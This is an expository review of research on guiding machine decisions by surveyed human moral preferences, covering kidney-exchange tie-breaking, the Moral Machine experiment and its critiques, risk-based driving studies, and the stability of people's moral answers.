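# Using measured human moral preferences to guide machine decisions

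## What it means to guide a machine by measured moral preferences

Some computer programs make choices that most people would regard as moral, and one proposal for guiding them is to ask the public. Researchers present moral dilemmas to many people, look for the pattern in their answers, and build that pattern into the software. One example is kidney exchange, in which patients who need a transplant swap donors because their bodies would reject their own willing donors' kidneys. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to do the matching because there are too many possible combinations for a person to search.

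The algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that yields the most transplants, and sometimes there is a tie. Suppose that one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not with both, so one patient goes without a kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, used a survey to break ties like this. They paid 289 participants on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer 28 questions each about which of two imaginary patients should get a single kidney. One patient might be a 30-year-old who, before diagnosis, had one alcoholic drink a month, and the other a 70-year-old who had five a day. The researchers turned the answers into a score for each type of patient, and in a simulated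 exchange the program gave priority to patients with higher scores. They presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their scores on real patients.

The full procedure has six steps, though not every project includes all of them.

1. Researchers choose the attributes, which are the features of the people or outcomes that the questions will mention, such as age, number of lives or drinking habits.
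2. They ask respondents to make pairwise comparisons, questions that describe two options and require a choice between them.
3. They fit a preference model to the answers, a formula that predicts what a respondent would choose in cases nobody asked about.
4. They apply an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one decision, for instance by averaging or by a vote.
5. They correct the result, if they think that something influenced the answers that ought not to count.
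6. Programmers install what is left in the software, usually within limits (the kidney scores only ever decide between solutions with the same number of transplants).

### Moral preferences, tastes and interests

In this line of research, a moral preference is a person's answer, recorded in an experiment, to the question of which of two outcomes ought to happen in a moral dilemma. The word "preference" is slightly misleading because in everyday speech it means a taste or a wish for oneself, like wanting tea rather than coffee. A respondent can have a moral preference between two outcomes while intensely disliking both.

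Self-interest is harder to exclude. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in which US residents considered driverless cars that could save pedestrians by killing their own passengers. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. But their median stated likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first.

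In another of the surveys, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, to rate how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received medians of 50, 50 and 33 points respectively. The same people rated the same algorithm differently depending on the question, and only the question about morality measures a moral preference. Bonnefon and colleagues were cautious about how long the purchase figures would hold, because they collected them at the very start of public debate on the subject.

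A moral preference is also less than a considered moral judgement. The idea of a considered judgement comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a method for settling ethical disputes that starts from the judgements of people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the human interests at stake and try hard to overcome their prejudices. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, concede that few people answering a survey come close to this. Participants in the kidney survey, for example, took seven minutes on average, or about fifteen seconds per comparison, including the time spent reading the instructions.

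### What people think and what ought to happen

Suppose a coastguard vessel can reach only one of two lifeboats before a storm overturns them. One boat holds one person and the other holds five. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, reports a survey that asked members of the public whether to save one life, save five or toss a coin. Of 109 respondents, 107 chose to save the five. The philosopher John Taurek, who devised the lifeboat case, had argued for tossing a coin because it gives all six people an equal chance of living.

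The survey is good evidence that very few people agree with Taurek, but it does not show that he is wrong. A fact about how things are, including what people believe, does not by itself settle how things ought to be. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025) treats the gap as a reason to build machines on principles that have their own justification.

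We need an extra premise to get from the survey to an instruction for a machine. One possible premise is that a moral view deserves more trust when people in many cultures share it. Another is that public support counts in favor of a policy in a democracy. Savulescu and colleagues accept qualified versions of both, but these are moral and political claims that no amount of survey data can establish.

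The same point came up earlier in machine ethics, the field that tries to give computers some capacity for moral decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) expected some philosophers to complain that bringing in psychology would confuse the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They thought it was too early to exclude psychology, because appropriate emotional reactions might prove crucial to how people develop morally.

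### The trolley problem

Many of the dilemmas in this research are based on one that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track. The driver can steer it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. In a well-known variant, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a footbridge into the trolley's path. One death would save five in both cases, yet people respond differently. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) observe that most people feel some conflict about the footbridge case but lean towards not pushing. Comparing such variants lets researchers find out what affects people's judgments besides the number of deaths.

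Moral theories also disagree about the original case. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, hold that the driver must turn the trolley. Some deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights, hold that turning it is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin.

Allen and colleagues suggested in 2006 that driverless trains might be the first machines to face trolley-like choices. Driverless cars caught the public's attention instead, above all through the Moral Machine, a website that put such choices about cars to people all over the world. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a programmer, unlike the trolley driver, can only decide beforehand how much value the car will assign to each kind of person or thing it may encounter.

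### Building morality from the top down or the bottom up

There are two broad ways of settling those values, which Allen, Smit and Wallach name in the subtitle of *Artificial morality* (2005). In the top-down approach, engineers pick a moral theory and encode it, and the machine applies the theory to the facts of each case. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from many examples to predict human judgements about particular cases.

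The main trouble with working from the top down is choosing a moral theory. Ethicists defend many, and it is hard to see what would entitle an engineer to insist on one. Even if everyone agreed on a theory, a programmer would still have to work with vague moral rules. Greene and colleagues note that "don't kill", for example, does not specify which of a machine's movements would count as killing. Freedman and colleagues worry that a computer told to minimise harm might calculate that killing all humans would do so in the long run.

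Learning from people's judgements avoids having to choose a moral theory, but a program may learn the wrong thing from the examples. It may rely on superficial features that happen to predict people's answers in the training cases, and then fail in new ones. It may also predict correctly that people will call an act wrong without giving a usable account of why. Defenders of the approach sometimes compare it with the way children learn morality from the cases they meet. Allen and colleagues found little reassurance in the comparison, because children who learn this way do not reliably become moral adults.

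The program can learn only from what the examples contain, so how somebody describes them matters a good deal. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a runaway train that will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. The paper represents the case in the standard notation of game theory, as a tree of possible actions with the result for each person at the end of every branch. The two branches are identical except for which person dies. Many people see a large moral difference between letting someone die and causing a death, but the notation doesn't record it. The paper therefore proposes labelling one action at each decision point as the passive one, which, in the terms of the six steps, adds an attribute. It assumed that dilemmas would have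 to reach the machine in some abstract form like this, because the programs of 2017 could not handle verbal descriptions. Language models now accept dilemmas as ordinary text, which removes that constraint, although somebody still decides what the text mentions.

The kidney project falls between the two approaches. Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), called the method bottom-up. The 2020 paper calls it a hybrid, which seems the better description. The list of attributes that may count is already a small piece of moral theory, imposed on the program from the top down. Only the weights, the numbers that set how much each type of patient counts, come from people's choices. Unusually, the list also came from the public. Before the main survey, 100 other participants each named four attributes that a kidney policy "morally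 ought to take into account" and four that it ought not.

### Where the idea came from

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to set out a complete system of this sort for driverless cars. It starts from the absence of any agreed specification of correct ethical principles, and cites an earlier remark by computer scientists working on fairness that in such a situation one must use an approximation "as agreed upon by society".

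The remark comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), where it has a much narrower scope. They were writing about programs that sort people, such as a bank's program for deciding which credit card offer to show. They define fairness as treating similar people similarly. They assume a measure of the distance between any two people for a given task, running from 0 to 1, and require that the two people's chances of each outcome differ overall by no more than that distance. Ideally the measure captures how similar people truly are. Where the truth is unavailable, it may be society's best approximation, open to public discussion and revision. They expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically supply the measure, and they did not propose polling people about moral dilemmas.

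Noothigattu and colleagues adopted the phrase and asked how society could agree on an approximation to ethics when even ethicists cannot. They proposed aggregating people's opinions, an idea they credited to two position papers. In the earlier one, Greene and colleagues drew on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They asked whether ethical principles could enter a collective decision as the preferences of one more participant, a "dummy agent". They also warned that a system that aggregates only preferences may reach outcomes that follow no ethical principle, so they wanted a procedure in which preferences could not override the principles.

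The second position paper, by Conitzer and colleagues, is closer to what researchers went on to build. People would judge a set of dilemmas, and a program would learn from their judgements which actions count as right or wrong. Where people disagreed, designers could use the values of one chosen group, use only the values that everyone shared, or let a model of each person's values vote on the case. Conitzer and colleagues hoped that the result would be morally better than any individual, because combining many people's judgements would reduce the effect of each person's own mistakes. However, it would not correct a mistake that most people make.

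### Matching people or correcting them

How a machine should handle people's shared mistakes depends on its purpose. If the aim is to match human judgement, it should choose what people, taken together, would choose, and if the aim is to correct that judgement, it should choose what they would choose without their biases and mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues anticipated this choice in discussing framing effects, where two wordings of the same dilemma reliably draw different answers. They wrote that a machine meant to mirror human judgement would have to reproduce the effect, whereas one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it.

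Race in the kidney survey illustrates the disagreement. Most participants did not think race an acceptable basis for deciding who gets a kidney, and the patient descriptions left it out. Suppose the researchers had included it, and participants' choices had favoured patients of one race. A program built to match those choices would favour them too, while one built on the correcting aim would give race no weight, however strong the pattern. But participants could have produced the pattern while sincerely rejecting it. Freedman and colleagues expect this of people, who often show racial and gender biases that they would not want a machine to copy. Someone who favours matching could then reply that the machine should match what people say should count, rather than how they choose between two patients.

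Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, want much more correction than that. They would let preferences shape the design of driverless cars only after screening them for bias, and then only as far as the preferences agree with major ethical theories. Hardly anyone would dispute that preferences based on race need correcting. But participants in the kidney survey also tended to pass over heavy drinkers, and it is much less clear whether that is a bias or a value.

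## How the Moral Machine measured what people prefer

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whom a driverless car should kill. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the site in June 2016, and it spread far more widely than they expected. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

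The team needed that many answers because they wanted to weigh nine attributes against one another in each country, and nine attributes combine into millions of different dilemmas. An ordinary survey can vary only two or three attributes at a time. A game that people would pass on to their friends could collect enough answers. At the end of each session, the site showed visitors how their choices compared with other people's and let them share the summary on social media.

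### Thirteen accidents

In every dilemma, a driverless car's brakes fail just before a pedestrian crossing, and the car can either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male athlete, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors see a picture of each outcome under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and click on the one they prefer. They can open a written description if the picture is unclear.

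A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 test species, number of lives, age, sex, physical fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The program is designed to keep the two groups alike in other respects. In a dilemma about sex, a female athlete on one side is matched with a male athlete on the other, and in a dilemma about numbers, the larger group contains everyone in the smaller group plus at least one more. The program also varies three features at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

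### From 40 million choices to nine numbers

Researchers can learn very little from a single answer. Someone who keeps the car on course in the example above may want to save the boy, think that a car should protect its passengers, blame the pedestrians for ignoring the signal, or dislike making the car swerve. Because the scenarios vary randomly, researchers can separate these motives by comparing many answers.

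Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 dilemmas each present a choice between sparing one child and sparing one elderly person. The child is in the car's path in 200 of them, and the elderly person is in the other 200.

| Who is in the car's path | Choices to spare the child | Choices to spare the elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| The child (200 dilemmas) | 140 | 60 |
| The elderly person (200 dilemmas) | 160 | 40 |
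| Total | 300 | 100 |

Respondents spared the child 75% of the time and the elderly person 25% of the time, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers give the effect of staying on course. A car that stays on course kills whoever is in its path. Respondents chose this outcome 60 times when the child was in the path and 160 times when the elderly person was, for a total of 220 times out of 400, or 55%. They chose to swerve 45% of the time, so the effect of staying on course is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

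The reluctance to swerve does not distort the figure for age, because it favors the child in half the dilemmas and the elderly person in the other half. If the researchers had always put the elderly person in the car's path, they would have measured an age effect of 0.60 and mistaken some of the reluctance to swerve for a preference for the young.

Statisticians call this figure the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the probability that respondents spare a group with a given attribute, minus the probability that they spare a group without it, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. The calculation assumes that people's answers do not depend on which dilemmas they have already seen or on which side of the screen an outcome appears. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions and found similar effects at all 13 positions in a session and on both sides of the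 screen. Among other adjustments, they compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without traffic signals, because passengers cannot jaywalk.

The AMCE is an average over people, so it doesn't show how much their preferences differ. An effect of 0.50 could mean that every respondent spares the child three times in four, or that three quarters of respondents always spare the child and the rest never do. A machine that followed the average would disappoint nobody very badly in the first population, but it would disappoint a quarter of people every time in the second.

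Each measured preference is also an average over situations. People strongly prefer sparing humans to sparing pets, but *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a reanalysis of the Moral Machine data, shows how much this depends on which human. In one set of dilemmas with a dog on the other side, users spared a homeless person 79% of the time if that person was crossing legally and 61% if not. They spared a criminal 50% of the time if crossing legally and 37% if not. Participants in a new experiment on the same dilemmas spared the criminal more often, at 65% and 63%, but still less often than the homeless person. A program that used only the average effect of being human would miss these differences.

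The size of an effect depends on which dilemmas respondents see. In the main data, dilemmas about sex always set women against men. When both groups are men, a preference for sparing one sex cannot affect the choice. Awad and colleagues expected that including dilemmas like this, with the same kind of character on both sides, in equal proportion would halve the effects of sex, age, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the effect of crossing legally. So the AMCEs are not fixed measures of moral importance that a programmer can copy into a car.

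### What people chose

The worldwide averages favoured, from the strongest preference to the weakest:

1. humans over pets
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers
5. people of higher social status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the large
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

The effect of age was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, a split of roughly 53 to 47. Legality and status had similar effects, and their order reversed in some of the team's breakdowns of the data. To get a cleaner comparison, the team measured the effect of status using only dilemmas that set homeless people against business executives, leaving out doctors, criminals and pregnant women.

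Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and spared the criminal less often than the dog.

### Where countries differ

The researchers calculated all nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

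Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status than respondents elsewhere, while respondents in the Southern cluster had a much stronger preference for sparing both groups. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference than the other clusters for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was about the same across all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

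These are mostly differences of degree, which the project's public website makes easy to misread. It rescales each country's result so that the weakest preference among 117 countries becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) collects the scores for four countries:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
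|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. Before rescaling, most countries' effects for this attribute are roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and even at the lower end of that range people spared the larger group about 70% of the time.

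Some of the differences between countries correlate with their culture, institutions and economies. Respondents from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more people, and those from collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older members of the community, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Those from countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving people of high status, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. Awad and colleagues did not claim to know the causes, but they took the correlations as a sign that the answers were meaningful. This seems right, since careless clicking would be unlikely to reproduce known cultural differences. But the correlations cannot show that the average for a country's respondents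 is accurate for its whole population.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine collected answers from people who found the site and chose to play, rather than from a sample chosen by the researchers. The researchers know the characteristics only of visitors who filled in an optional survey, and they analysed 492,921 of these visitors. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

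Within this group, the differences between men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious respondents were small. None of the six characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. A more balanced sample is therefore less likely to overturn the main results.

Awad and colleagues tested this for the United States. They divided respondents into groups by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each group by its share of the American population in census data. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. However, this correction assumes that, within each group, people who play an online game about driverless cars have the same moral preferences as people who don't. The researchers called this a strong assumption, and they did not repeat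 the correction for the other 129 countries.

Another problem with the worldwide figures is that they depend on how many people happened to visit from each country. The team left these proportions as they were rather than count every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, or weight countries by population, which would let the largest dominate. They described the respondents as roughly the internet-connected, technically minded people most likely to buy self-driving cars first. That describes the data reasonably well, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who never buy one.

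### What happens when people can choose equality

Users of the Moral Machine cannot say that a car should ignore a person's sex, because every choice kills one group and spares another. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice produced much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally.

In their first study, they recruited samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom, with 2,352 participants after exclusions. They asked participants directly about one attribute at a time. Half of the participants had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

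With two options, the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, which suggests that the skewed sample did not create the pattern, at least in these two countries. When equal treatment was a third option, most people chose it on every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of people with two options saved the women, but 97.9% of those with three options chose equal treatment.

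Because "treat equally" sounds nicer than "kill", Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Legality was the exception, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve, and the other also considered personal features. Most participants (89.9%) chose the car that ignored personal features.

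They added that the example of race from the kidney survey also applies here. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, racial bias in the totals would not show that people want racist cars.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the result but thought Bigman and Gray's method had its own bias. The first two options in the original question used the word "kill", but the third did not. It would have been equally accurate for the third option to say that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that the less flattering wording in the second study had already reduced support for equality by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also argued that Moral Machine users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves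 when choosing. If most users had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

Their best evidence came from part of the website that they had not reported before. After the 13 dilemmas, users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course was the midpoint. Users clearly favoured one side on species, number of lives, age and legality. Status was the only attribute on which the slider answers contradicted the dilemma answers. Users had tended to save executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but then said that status should not matter. The team suggested that the dilemma choices reflected an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

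The sliders are not a neutral test either, because each one started at a position the site had estimated from the user's own choices. A person who wanted equality had to drag the slider to the middle, and some probably stopped short. The team found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, but this check doesn't correct for sliders that were moved too little.

The two sides are closer on most attributes than their exchange suggests. Both methods show strong support for saving more people, and equality is the most common answer on sex, fitness and status when people are able to choose it. The main disagreement is over age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users clearly favoured the young. Nobody has shown which answer people would stand by, and the question matters in practice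 because a German government commission has ruled out distinctions by age.

### What people say and what they would buy

Three members of the Moral Machine team had already encountered a similar problem in their 2015 surveys. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but would rather buy cars that put their passengers first.

In the surveys, only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing a car's passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved. Participants did not want the government to require such sacrifices, even when a car could save ten people by killing only its passenger. They rated how likely they were to buy a car on a scale of up to 100, and the median was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if driverless cars are much safer than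 human drivers, a law requiring the cars to sacrifice their passengers could put buyers off and so cause more deaths than it prevents.

All of these answers are stated preferences, which come from what people say about hypothetical choices rather than from what they do. Nobody in the study bought a car, so we shouldn't assume that the answers about buying are more honest than the answers about morality. They answer different questions, and a person can consistently think that every car should minimise deaths while not wanting to be the only one who owns such a car. Economists call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if all cooperate but each person is tempted to let others do it.

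A related objection is that people in real emergencies would not act on the views they express in surveys. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) answer that this does not matter for their purpose, because a driver in a crash has a fraction of a second and acts on reflex, whereas a programmer can decide in advance. They therefore consider people's views when they have time to think a better guide than their reactions in a panic. This seems right about reflexes, but it is less convincing about purchases, which people also have time to think about and can base on self-interest.

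### Risk instead of certain death

Each Moral Machine scenario specifies exactly who is in front of the car and who will die, information a real car does not have. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made this objection in 2016, before the Moral Machine's results appeared. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that driving involves continuously managing probabilities, and that sudden choices between two certain deaths are a poor model of it. The distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead, or from a cyclist it is passing, affects who bears risk on every journey.

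Awad and colleagues deliberately left options such as slowing down and stopping safely out of the Moral Machine, because most people would have picked them and revealed nothing about their priorities. They describe a more realistic case, which they call a statistical trolley problem. For example, if ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, one program for driverless cars might reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs result in 20 deaths, and choosing between them may mean choosing how far the car keeps from cyclists. They say that the Moral Machine's data are only a starting point for solving this problem.

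Even a strict utilitarian need not accept that preferences about certain deaths can be extended to risks by multiplying by the probabilities. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) compares a one-in-two risk that one person dies with a one-in-three risk that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 against about 0.67, but expected deaths are only one of several ways a utilitarian might evaluate a risk.

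People do not seem to multiply the probability of injury by the number of people at risk either. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants to program a car that must either hit a wall, endangering its driver, or drive on towards five pedestrians. In one experiment the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk of serious injury, which rose in steps from 10% to 90%. Driving on always put five times as many people at that risk, so someone minimizing expected injuries would have made the same choice at every step. The 94 participants instead became less willing to hit the wall as the risk rose.

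A second experiment, with 276 participants, varied the two risks separately. People were more willing to hit the wall when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. In a third experiment, 111 participants set the level of risk to the pedestrians at which the car should switch to hitting the wall. This level rose with the driver's risk, but more slowly, so people would accept a somewhat greater risk to the driver to protect five others. Their choices fell between minimising expected injuries and always protecting the driver. The participants were online volunteers from the United States who chose for an imaginary car, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their exact size.

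Krügel and Uhl used a scenario even less like the trolley problem. They showed a driverless car travelling between two other road users to 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, sex and region. Participants could slide the car left or right through 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle, and moving the car closer to one road user made a crash with that one more likely. Any crash would kill everyone involved.

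When each of the neighbouring cars had one passenger, participants put the driverless car almost exactly in the middle. When one had more, they moved the driverless car towards the car with fewer people, by about two positions for each extra passenger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash overall to make the worst crash less likely, whereas a system designed only to avoid collisions would stay in the middle.

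Participants did much the same when told to imagine themselves inside the driverless car, even though leaving the middle put them at greater risk. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so confusion does not explain the result. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, and that the social dilemma of driverless cars may therefore be milder in ordinary traffic.

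The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since a small risk is a much smaller sacrifice. But the comparison with the 2015 surveys is weak evidence for it. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is close to a moral question, and the earlier participants also approved of sacrifice when asked about morality. They became reluctant when they considered buying the car. To show that risk eases the dilemma, researchers would need to ask people whether they would buy a car that stays in the middle or one that moves over for others. Krügel and Uhl suggest a version of the experiment in which participants lose real money when their car crashes.

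Uncertainty may also strengthen the preference for doing nothing, which was the weakest of the nine preferences measured by the Moral Machine. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes experiments by Björn Meder and colleagues on driving decisions under risk and uncertainty. Participants were consistently more likely to say that a driverless car should never swerve than to say so of a human driver. If this holds up, a preference that looked negligible in the Moral Machine, where participants knew who would die, could become important on real roads.

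### Repeating the experiment

Studies that kept the original format have mostly reproduced the original results. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann showed the Moral Machine's pictures to 34 participants while recording their brain activity, and reproduced most of the behavioural findings. The sample was small and the participants faced the same forced choice, so the study cannot resolve Bigman and Gray's objection.

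The main preferences do not seem to depend on the Moral Machine's cartoonish pictures. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which participants drove through virtual reality and had to choose which obstacle to hit. These participants also tended to spare humans over animals, groups over individuals and the young over the old. Another study found no significant difference between text, video and virtual reality in dilemmas about whom to sacrifice.

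Ordinary driving may be different. Cecchini and colleagues gave 457 professional ethicists short stories about everyday traffic, either as text or as video. In one, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The ethicists rated the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10 for acceptability. Those who watched the videos gave higher average ratings to drivers who obeyed the rules (4.94 against 3.28), while those who read the text gave higher ratings to drivers who broke them (5.17 against 3.79). Whether the trip ended in a collision clearly affected the ratings for the text but barely affected those for the video.

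The researchers could not say why the preference for obeying the rules reversed. Readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver or thought the violation trivial. The ethicists were also judging human drivers, some of whom the stories described as abusive parents, rather than instructing a car. Still, a manufacturer asking how strictly its cars should follow traffic rules could get opposite answers from the same stories, depending on whether it wrote them down or filmed them.

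## Whether people give the same moral answer twice

The Moral Machine and the kidney survey each treated a person's answer on one occasion as evidence of that person's moral preference. This is reasonable only if the person would have answered the same way on another day. Psychologists often check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice, but researchers who collect moral preferences for machines rarely do.

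Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that moral answers are different from food choices, which can change from day to day without anyone minding. If someone calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, one of the two answers must be wrong. A programmer who wants to build that person's view into a machine can't tell which answer to use.

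*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measures stability by asking a person the same question many times and calculating how often they make their more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, an even split. Even at 80% stability, two of a person's answers drawn at random will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

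### The same patients on ten different days

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies of kidney allocation on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They asked participants to complete ten sessions in two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the patients' positions on the screen to make the repeats harder to notice.

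The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

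The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 and 52 people respectively. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than most, so ordinary survey respondents may change their answers more often than these participants did.

On the easy pairs, participants agreed with one another more than 99% of the time and were about 99% stable. On the hard pairs in the second study, average stability was between 86% and 88%. Only one of the first study's hard pairs really divided people, and stability on it was 90%. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial pairs roughly 10 to 18% of the time, although their averages for individual pairs range from 10 to 14%. On a given hard pair, some people never changed their answer and others chose each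 option equally often. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Haste does not seem to cause the inconsistency. On the hard pairs in the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from it and 9.1 when they did not. The amount of information does not explain much either. One easy pair differed on all five attributes, as the hard pairs did, and people were still 99% stable on it.

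Stability depended on how close the decision was. The researchers estimated the weight each participant gave to each attribute, then used those weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer together (a correlation of 0.43). The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights, and someone who splits evenly on a pair will tend to get a model that scores both patients alike. But the response times also suggest that people waver on close calls. This is a problem for anyone building a model, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one attribute off against another.

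The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session, so they repeated this with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and those models agreed about 88% of the time. They took the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide between sessions. That may be true, but someone with constant weights who answered close calls roughly at random would also produce a gap.

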